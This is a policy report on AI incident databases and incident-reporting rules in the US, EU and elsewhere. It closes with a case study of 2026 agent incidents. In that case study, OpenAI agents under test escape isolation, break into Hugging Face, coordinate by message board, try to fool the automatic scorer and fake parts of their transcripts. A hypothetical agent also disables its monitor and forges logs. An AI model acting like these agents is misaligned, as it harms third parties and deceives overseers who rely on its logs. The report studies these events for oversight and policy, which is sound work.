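The OECD's monitor uses Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software then classifies each event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and writes a short explanation. By mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many cases as the AI Incident Database.

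Much of the difference comes from what the monitor includes. The hazards it listed for 10 November 2026 included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components and a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years. It listed a planned cut of 850 jobs at Qantas as an incident, on the grounds that the harm had already happened. Another entry's summary describes significant financial fraud by hackers in India who used AI agents, but the reason given for its label is that no harm has occurred yet.

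The two collections can also differ on whether the same kind of event counts as an incident. In November 2026 the monitor listed a breach in which a security firm exploited a flaw in third-party software and exposed the details of more than 100 Korean corporate accounts with the chatbot Claude. Atherton and McGregor's rules would probably exclude it, because Claude did nothing to cause the breach.

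### Why can't we read rising counts as a rising accident rate?

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported that the database held over 750 incidents. By mid-November 2026 the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1828. The table shows how many incident numbers the editors assigned in each period. It draws on three editions of the quarterly *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2025) and Atherton's roundups of February and August 2026. The figures for February to April and for the latest period come from subtracting one incident number from another.

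| Period | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 (three and a half months) | 210 |

These dates show when editors added the cases, not when the events happened. In the spring of 2026, Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier ones. Judging by their titles, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July came from Kosovo. Those 148 were 39 more than in the previous quarter, so his search could account for more than a third of the increase. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

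Even a perfectly steady editor would not solve the problem. The number of accidents on record depends on three things:

recorded accidents = number of uses × accidents per use × capture rate

The same count of recorded accidents can be consistent with AI becoming much safer or much more dangerous, depending on what share of accidents gets recorded. Suppose recorded accidents rise from 100 to 150 in a year when the use of AI doubles. If the share recorded stays the same, accidents per use have fallen by a quarter. If journalists and editors now find a 50% larger share of accidents, accidents per use have fallen by half. But if the press has lost interest and the share recorded has halved, accidents per use have risen by 50%.

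Nobody knows how often AI systems are used or what share of their accidents is recorded. Researchers could measure how much harm hospital reports missed by examining a random sample of patients' records. A similar study of AI would need a random sample of what AI systems had done, which only the companies that run them could provide.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts press coverage into 14 themes and finds that some have grown as a share of coverage over time while others have shrunk. The OECD also notes that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A surge in articles about new products would lower that share even if AI were no safer. Long-run comparisons are also difficult because the OECD's monitor used a different method before November 2024, which its *Event Registry data* describes.

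One entry can also cover very different amounts of harm. Atherton's August 2026 list has one entry for a robotaxi that caught fire after driving over a firework and one for Discord's moderation software, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Better sorting can't fix this or recover cases that nobody submitted. MIT's tracker uses language models to sort the same database's reports under five classification schemes (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026), so it has the same gaps.

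### What researchers have learned from the records

The records are more useful for learning how harm happens than how often it happens. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET study, drew on more than 200 incidents to identify six ways AI leads to harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. This report calls the other three accidents.

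In an AI failure, the system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, and it made mistakes for more than 19% of them. Neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look.

Human oversight can fail too. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had paid someone else to take their English test for a British visa. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have raised doubts about the software. Staff still judged more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas.

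Hoffmann calls the last type integration harm, in which a system works as intended but doesn't suit the place where people use it. In Chicago, for example, police went out about 70 times a day on alerts from gunshot detectors, and they became slower to reach people who had called for help.

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases Hoffmann couldn't tell whether somebody had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, because the reports didn't identify the system. She also warns that the press favours dramatic stories, so integration harm may be more common than it looks. Testing the software alone would probably not have prevented either the visa case or the Chicago case.

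Hoffmann claims, less convincingly, that a system's capabilities are only weakly related to its risk of harm. Many of the harmful systems in the database were simple, but simple systems have been in use for longer and in great numbers. Without knowing how often people used each kind, we can't tell which is more dangerous per use.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept the criticism that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid the same mistake. They instead analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports to find out who takes responsibility after an incident.

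In 2023, the database's editors began labelling public responses from the companies involved in incidents, hoping the companies would explain what had gone wrong. They had applied the label to 163 reports about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only five were official responses that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and none had enough technical detail to learn from. One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Most of the rest were comments companies had made to journalists or regulators, or reactions from victims, campaigners and politicians.

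Richards and colleagues also found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. One company had both built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. The second group had just 48 incidents, so the gap could be due to chance. The labels also mix companies' answers with other people's protests, which were common when nobody knew who had made a deepfake. The evidence is stronger for the finding that companies almost never volunteer a useful explanation.

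### A common form for reports

In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, a standard form that any country can adapt. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, include what happened, who was harmed, how severe the harm was, and what data and model the system used. The OECD drew on the AI Incident Database, its own incident monitor and its portal for product recalls. If countries collected the same items, researchers could combine their records and notice, for example, that one hiring tool had caused complaints in five places.

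The framework is voluntary, and people filling in its form can only report what they know. A journalist could complete the first few items about the Arkansas algorithm, but only the state agency or its supplier could explain how the software handled diabetes. To get that kind of detail reliably, a government probably has to require it from the company.

### Compulsory reports about automated driving

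Since June 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers crashes that involve a self-driving system or a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot. A crash can qualify if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The window matters because, as Hoffmann notes, NHTSA found many crashes in which Autopilot had returned control to the driver less than a second before impact.

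Originally, companies had one day after learning of a serious crash to report it, with an update on the tenth day. A crash counted as serious if it involved a death, an injury that needed hospital treatment, an airbag going off, a vehicle being towed away, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. In June 2025, NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. Companies report minor crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly, and since the change they have had to report only those where the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

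The order captures crashes that would never make the news, but its totals don't give a crash rate, because companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drove. They also don't reliably show which company is safest. A carmaker whose cars automatically send data back to the company will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to call, so better monitoring can make its cars look worse. Two companies may also report the same crash. When a company publishes its mileage, researchers can calculate a crash rate. Waymo's own researchers did this for 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found far fewer injury crashes than they would expect from human drivers.

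The order covers crashes, so it leaves out most near misses. The volunteer-run database includes some of them. Atherton lists a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposite lane and stopped near oncoming traffic, and a Waymo that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, prompting its passenger to get out. The order would not require a report of either incident unless it also led to a crash.

### The Cruise case

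Even a compulsory report is the company's own account of what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA and its ten-day update both left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Staff played a video of the accident at those meetings, but poor internet connections interrupted some of the showings, and nobody told the regulators what they had missed. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators more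 than a plan to deceive them.

California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

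The fines were small for a company that had spent billions of dollars, and losing the permits probably hurt it much more. The omission came to light because there was a video and more than one agency was asking questions. If an AI agent damaged a customer's files, the only full record might be a log on the developer's computers. A regulator that relied on a written summary could not easily discover what the summary left out.

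### Compulsory reports about medical devices

The AI Incident Database can list incidents years after they happen. Atherton's August 2026 list includes an allegation that TruDi, an AI-enabled surgical navigation system, contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation in May 2023. American regulators don't have to wait for the press to find such cases, because manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again, so the rule covers some near misses.

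Boris Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the FDA's public database of these reports for about 950 AI devices the agency authorised from 2010 to 2023. More than 90% of the reports were about two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Many reports also had blank standard fields, which makes it harder to work out what happened or compare devices.

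Two products are unlikely to have caused nearly all the harm from hundreds of devices. Their problems may be reported more often because patients can see that a glucose reading is absurd, or because the manufacturer is diligent about reporting. If software that reads scans misses a small tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and months later nobody may connect the late diagnosis with the software.

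Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's system suits devices that break, but AI can become less accurate without breaking, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients. Each wrong answer then looks like an ordinary misjudgement, so nobody has an obvious reason to report it. To find the problem, someone would have to keep comparing the software's answers with what later happened to the patients.

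## What are AI developers required or asked to report today?

US reporting rules for cars and medical devices cover particular products. California and the European Union now also require companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models to report certain serious events, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no such law and relies on voluntary guidance. Most binding duties apply only after serious harm, so developers can legally keep nearly all their near misses private.

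### Four sets of rules

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another safety authority | Very few | Exempt from public records requests | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
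| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another safety authority | Very few | Does not block other legal claims | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers |
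| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only as background to a serious incident | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | Providers of the systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No | Officials must protect trade secrets | Set by each member state |

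Both American states define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

### What is a critical safety incident?

SB 53 lists four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes or copies them, without permission, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
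- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

"Catastrophic" means that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done so in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

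These conditions exclude events that most people would expect developers to report to a government. If thieves copied the weights of the most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone was hurt. It also would not require a report if a chatbot's bad medical advice killed one patient, because the developer would not have lost control of the chatbot and one death is below the threshold of 50.

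Of the four provisions, only the one on deception covers an event before anything has gone badly wrong. But it leaves the developer to judge whether the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a developer that would rather not report has an incentive to decide that it doesn't.

New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely. The National Law Review (2026) notes that an inaccurate answer, a malfunction or a complaint does not automatically qualify as an incident. The main difference is how quickly developers must report. New York gives them 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they cannot wait for their own investigation to finish. They can correct the report later.

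The fines in both states apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents but does not face these fines. To prepare to enforce its law, New York has opened an online portal for filings, and in November 2026 its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

Large developers must also send both states regular summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. New York requires these within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The summaries could alert officials to a hazard before it causes harm, but they need not describe specific near misses.

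### What is a serious incident in Europe?

The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act, a single death caused by an AI system counts as a serious incident, and so does a hiring program unlawfully rejecting disabled applicants. Neither would normally count as a critical safety incident under California law.

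The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to report "without undue delay", which sets no fixed deadline. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show they are complying, sets specific ones. A signatory has two days to make a first report about disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights, or a model copying its own weights to an unauthorized location.

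The Code asks developers to report near misses only when they help explain a serious incident. For example, if a model nearly caused the same harm a dozen times before causing it, the developer's report should mention the pattern. The developer would not be asked to report those near misses if no serious incident followed.

High-risk AI systems are those used in areas where a mistake can do serious damage, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. A developer may never learn what its product did after the sale, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems address this. An employer that discovers a serious incident in its hiring software will have to tell the software's provider at once, and the provider will have to tell the authorities. This reporting depends on the employer noticing the incident. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August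 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts, so the people most likely to see the harm don't yet have a duty under these rules to report it.

### One event under several rules

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that one of its agents, while doing routine work, switched off a monitoring program and forged the logs to hide it. The agent did no other damage. If the company concludes that this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, it must report to New York by Thursday 4 March and to California by Tuesday 16 March. It would probably not have to report to the EU, because nobody has suffered serious harm. If the agent had also copied its own weights to an outside server, a company that had signed the Code would have five days to tell the AI Office.

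If the company decides that the agent was merely clumsy and the risk has not materially increased, it does not have to tell anyone, and competitors whose agents may be able to do the same thing will not hear about it. An employee who disagreed could go to the authorities, and SB 53 protects some employees who do. Otherwise the company's judgement would probably go unchallenged, because officials would not know about the incident.

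### What does the federal government ask for?

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, does cover this example. An agent that disables its own monitoring has compromised human oversight, so this is a control incident even though nobody was harmed. The guidance gives other examples, such as an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or spends money without authority.

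The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They group ten practices into five stages:

1. Prepare. Give each agent access only to what its task requires, tell it clearly what is out of bounds, and build a way to stop it quickly. Agree beforehand how to score the severity of incidents and near misses, and run drills.
2. Detect. Watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring works and that nobody can tamper with it.
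3. Respond. Keep and analyse the evidence, and shut down what the agent is doing.
4. Recover. Make sure the containment holds, and strengthen it, before letting agents resume.
5. Report. Coordinate with anyone affected, tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, and share information with the public.

The agencies also want developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report damage an agent has done to their systems. This is sensible, because someone whose server an agent has broken into may notice before the developer does.

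The guidance is the only one of these schemes designed to collect near misses in their own right, but it sets no threshold for how serious a near miss must be to be reported. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses, which suggests that a large company could have many near misses. Each company is to set its own criteria, and the agencies list a common severity score as future work. Until they produce one, two companies with identical agents could send the government very different numbers of reports, and officials could not tell which company had the bigger problem.

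The guidance also leaves out accidents in which an agent stays within its limits, so a program that follows its instructions and gives dangerous medical advice has not caused a control incident. It creates no new legal protection for companies that report, and the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may not cover an agent's own misbehaviour, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to say as little as possible.

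### Will reporting to the federal government become compulsory?

President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton called incident reporting a central priority. He wants a process that lets companies and federal agencies identify possible harm quickly and coordinate their response. He also said the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

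The Force also issued a statement that month describing reporting and fixing such incidents as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The administration did not point to a new law behind the statement, though some headlines presented it as a legal requirement. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays accounts by Anadolu and Axios, notes that there was no explanation of how anyone would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. Companies may still comply, since the government is a large customer and can put pressure on them in other ways.

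Earlier in the year, however, the administration had opposed a state reporting bill, Utah's HB 286. The bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days and publish safety plans, and it would have added protections for whistleblowers. In February the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

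### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a wider draft they released in June.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a list of critical safety incidents that looks almost the same as California's, but the bill would require developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, even if nobody was hurt. It would cover many events that developers need not report to California. How many is unclear because the bill does not define "loss of control." For example, the term might or might not include an agent that escapes a test network for ten minutes before an engineer stops it.

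Developers would have 72 hours to report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalty could reach $1 million a day for each violation and, unlike the fines in California and New York, would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

Only federal officials who needed the information would see the reports, but state attorneys general could also ask to receive them, and those who did could sue a developer for breaking the Act's reporting rules. The reporting section does not bar officials from using a company's disclosures against it, so a developer that reported honestly would be sending its account of what went wrong to people who could sue it. The fine for not reporting would still give it a reason to report, but perhaps not to disclose more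 than the form requires.

The Under Secretary would have to review each developer's report and, from 2028, send Congress and the president an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined. The summary might help lawmakers, but it would do little for an engineer at another company who needs to know this month that a safeguard doesn't work. The bill's reporting section does not provide for warning other developers in the meantime. The hospital systems had a similar weakness, since they collected reports more reliably than they acted on them.

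Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the Act. The bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, and an employee could presumably do the same. But an employee who knows that a company has broken its own safety rules without causing an incident would have no obvious way to report it.

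### Other bills in Congress

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, and would require companies to report certain incidents to the department within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". It would therefore not cover an unreleased agent that broke out of a test and into another company's network, as happened at Hugging Face that July. That incident prompted much of the interest in such bills.

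The exclusion makes some sense, because testers try to make models misbehave and shouldn't have to file a federal report every time they succeed. The FRONTIER Act handles this better. It excludes deception only when the developer designed the test to provoke it, and it has no general exemption for what an agent does during a test.

A third bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, has a single Republican sponsor. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June.

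### Should federal law override state law?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, outside audits and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. Despite the word "new", the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names three existing laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as targets. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

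Supporters of a single national rule say that companies cannot follow fifty sets of requirements. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, warned that states might define AI products differently and that the cost would fall hardest on smaller businesses. Fiefia, on the same panel, said states had acted because Congress had not, and that they could test different approaches for federal lawmakers to build on. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia particularly opposed a provision of the June draft that would block state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

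The labour federation AFL-CIO has also objected. Its president, Liz Shuler, rejects any attempt to stop states from protecting working people, MeriTalk reports in *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

The complaint about conflicting rules is weaker for incident reporting than for most other regulation. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a company that has written a report for New York can send much the same document to California. The rules cost small businesses little, because few spend enough on computing to be covered. Differing definitions are more of a nuisance, because a team dealing with an emergency would have to check the same facts against each one. But a company could avoid much of this work by reporting everything that meets the broadest definition.

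A better argument for a national system is that federal officials can do more with a report. A state emergency office is unlikely to have staff who can work out why an agent evaded its monitor, whereas CAISSI already tests these models. But Congress could create a federal reporting system without abolishing the state ones. Under SB 53, California can let developers satisfy its reporting rule by complying with an equivalent federal one.

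Trahan has moved towards such a compromise. In an outline published on 19 November 2026, she proposed a federal minimum that would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones in force. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that has fought every attempt to override state AI laws, also wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. The answer may be unclear if, for example, a state law sets a shorter reporting deadline than the federal one but covers fewer kinds of incidents.

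The administration has also tried to weaken state laws without going through Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws in court. Butler argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws by order. Developers would be unwise to assume the order has ended their duties in California or New York.

### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

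Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (September 2026) that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December. But Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November's elections and will take control in January.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version, which was still unpublished, would expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose more about AI systems that help to build their successors. Lieu still wanted Congress to pass his bill before the end of the session and was drafting another on testing, audits and disclosure.

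Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A federal duty to report is more likely than it was a year ago, because a new bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members plans to advance AI safety bills and the White House says it is considering mandatory reporting. But Trump would have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. His administration wants a single, light national standard, and many Democrats will not accept one that cancels stronger state laws.

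### The rest of the world

Few other governments have a working system. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators for *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), including whether they had mechanisms for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had "relatively stable arrangements" for this. Most did better on institutions and organisation, which suggests that setting up an office is easier than getting companies to report problems to it.

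The assessment is based on public information up to 31 August 2026, so it does not include the American guidance of October. The researchers warn against treating the results as a ranking. The indicator combines incidents with near misses, so it does not distinguish a country with a legal duty to report accidents from one with a programme for learning from near misses. If near misses had been counted separately, the share would probably have been even lower.

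China's binding rules come mainly from its content controls and cybersecurity law. Under measures in force since 2023, a company whose generative AI service produces illegal content, which in China includes some political speech, must stop producing it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one to four hours, depending on the rule that applies. These deadlines are much shorter than any in the American or European AI laws. Neither set of rules was written for AI agents that exceed their instructions, though the second could apply if an agent broke into a network or took a service offline.

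An AI agent can damage computers in another country within minutes. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Each government can warn the other only about incidents it knows about, and what the US government knows still depends largely on what companies choose to report.

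## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about disclosure?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced this the day after it linked the break-in to its agents, and other developers then disclosed incidents of their own. No law forced most of these announcements, so the cases show how well disclosure works when companies decide for themselves what to reveal. Where the dates are public, companies usually reported a break-in within days or weeks of discovering it. But discovery could take months, and companies did not share earlier warning signs with outsiders.

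### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, agents left messages for one another on an internal server and got onto the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
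| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity | Staff on call traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, and rebuilt it | OpenAI told the maker of the server software about a flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public and law enforcement, but not whose agents they were |
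| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports | The public |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, but people at OpenAI had seen warning signs seven weeks before the public heard about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the 5 July emergency did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

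Something similar happened at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, when an engineer understood the danger but nobody with authority settled the matter. The staff on call in June had some excuse, because ExploitGym tasks involve hacking and suspicious activity was expected. It is harder to see why the agents' takeover of a server didn't prompt a wider search.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions without learning which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in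 Hugging Face's investigation. By comparing these records, the companies traced the attack to an OpenAI model.

Luck also helped OpenAI find out when it did. The alert of 19 July was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. If they had stopped after attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

The first public reports were incomplete. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later disclosed its agents' limited use of four accounts on other companies' services. He doesn't count this against disclosure, because a dated correction preserves a record of what a company knew at each stage. A company that waited until it was sure of everything would not have warned anyone in July.

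### What could outside investigators examine?

OpenAI invited two non-profits to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

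The investigators also revised the explanation of the agents' behavior. According to early accounts, such as the one in Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They had already worked out the answers by other means but expected the scorer to reject them.

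This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive. OpenAI's own analysis supports this. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Another developer could use this finding immediately by checking its own tests for impossible tasks.

METR also estimates that agents had faked small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes it found were experiments and easy to spot, but it can't rule out more convincing ones. Investigators will need a way to check an agent's log against records that the agent could not alter.

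OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the warnings in May and the later attack on its own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the security breach had gone;
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and what it planned to change;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

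OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR says the text notes any omission that matters to its conclusions. The investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR admits that this model made mistakes and that it can't rule out that the model misled them.

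METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It says its staff knew while drafting that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but any investigator who needs a company's permission to return will face the same pressure.

After the Potomac collision, the NTSB asked each organisation whether it had recognised the danger beforehand. No independent party has answered that question about OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that it was still unclear what the company knew and when. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB gets.

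The inquiry was still worthwhile. The investigators learned about the impossible tasks and the faked transcripts, which they could not have done if they had refused the terms. OpenAI also invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in their data, and each time they substantially revised their report.

### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

California's SB 53 did not require a report, according to the officials who administer it. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold." A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

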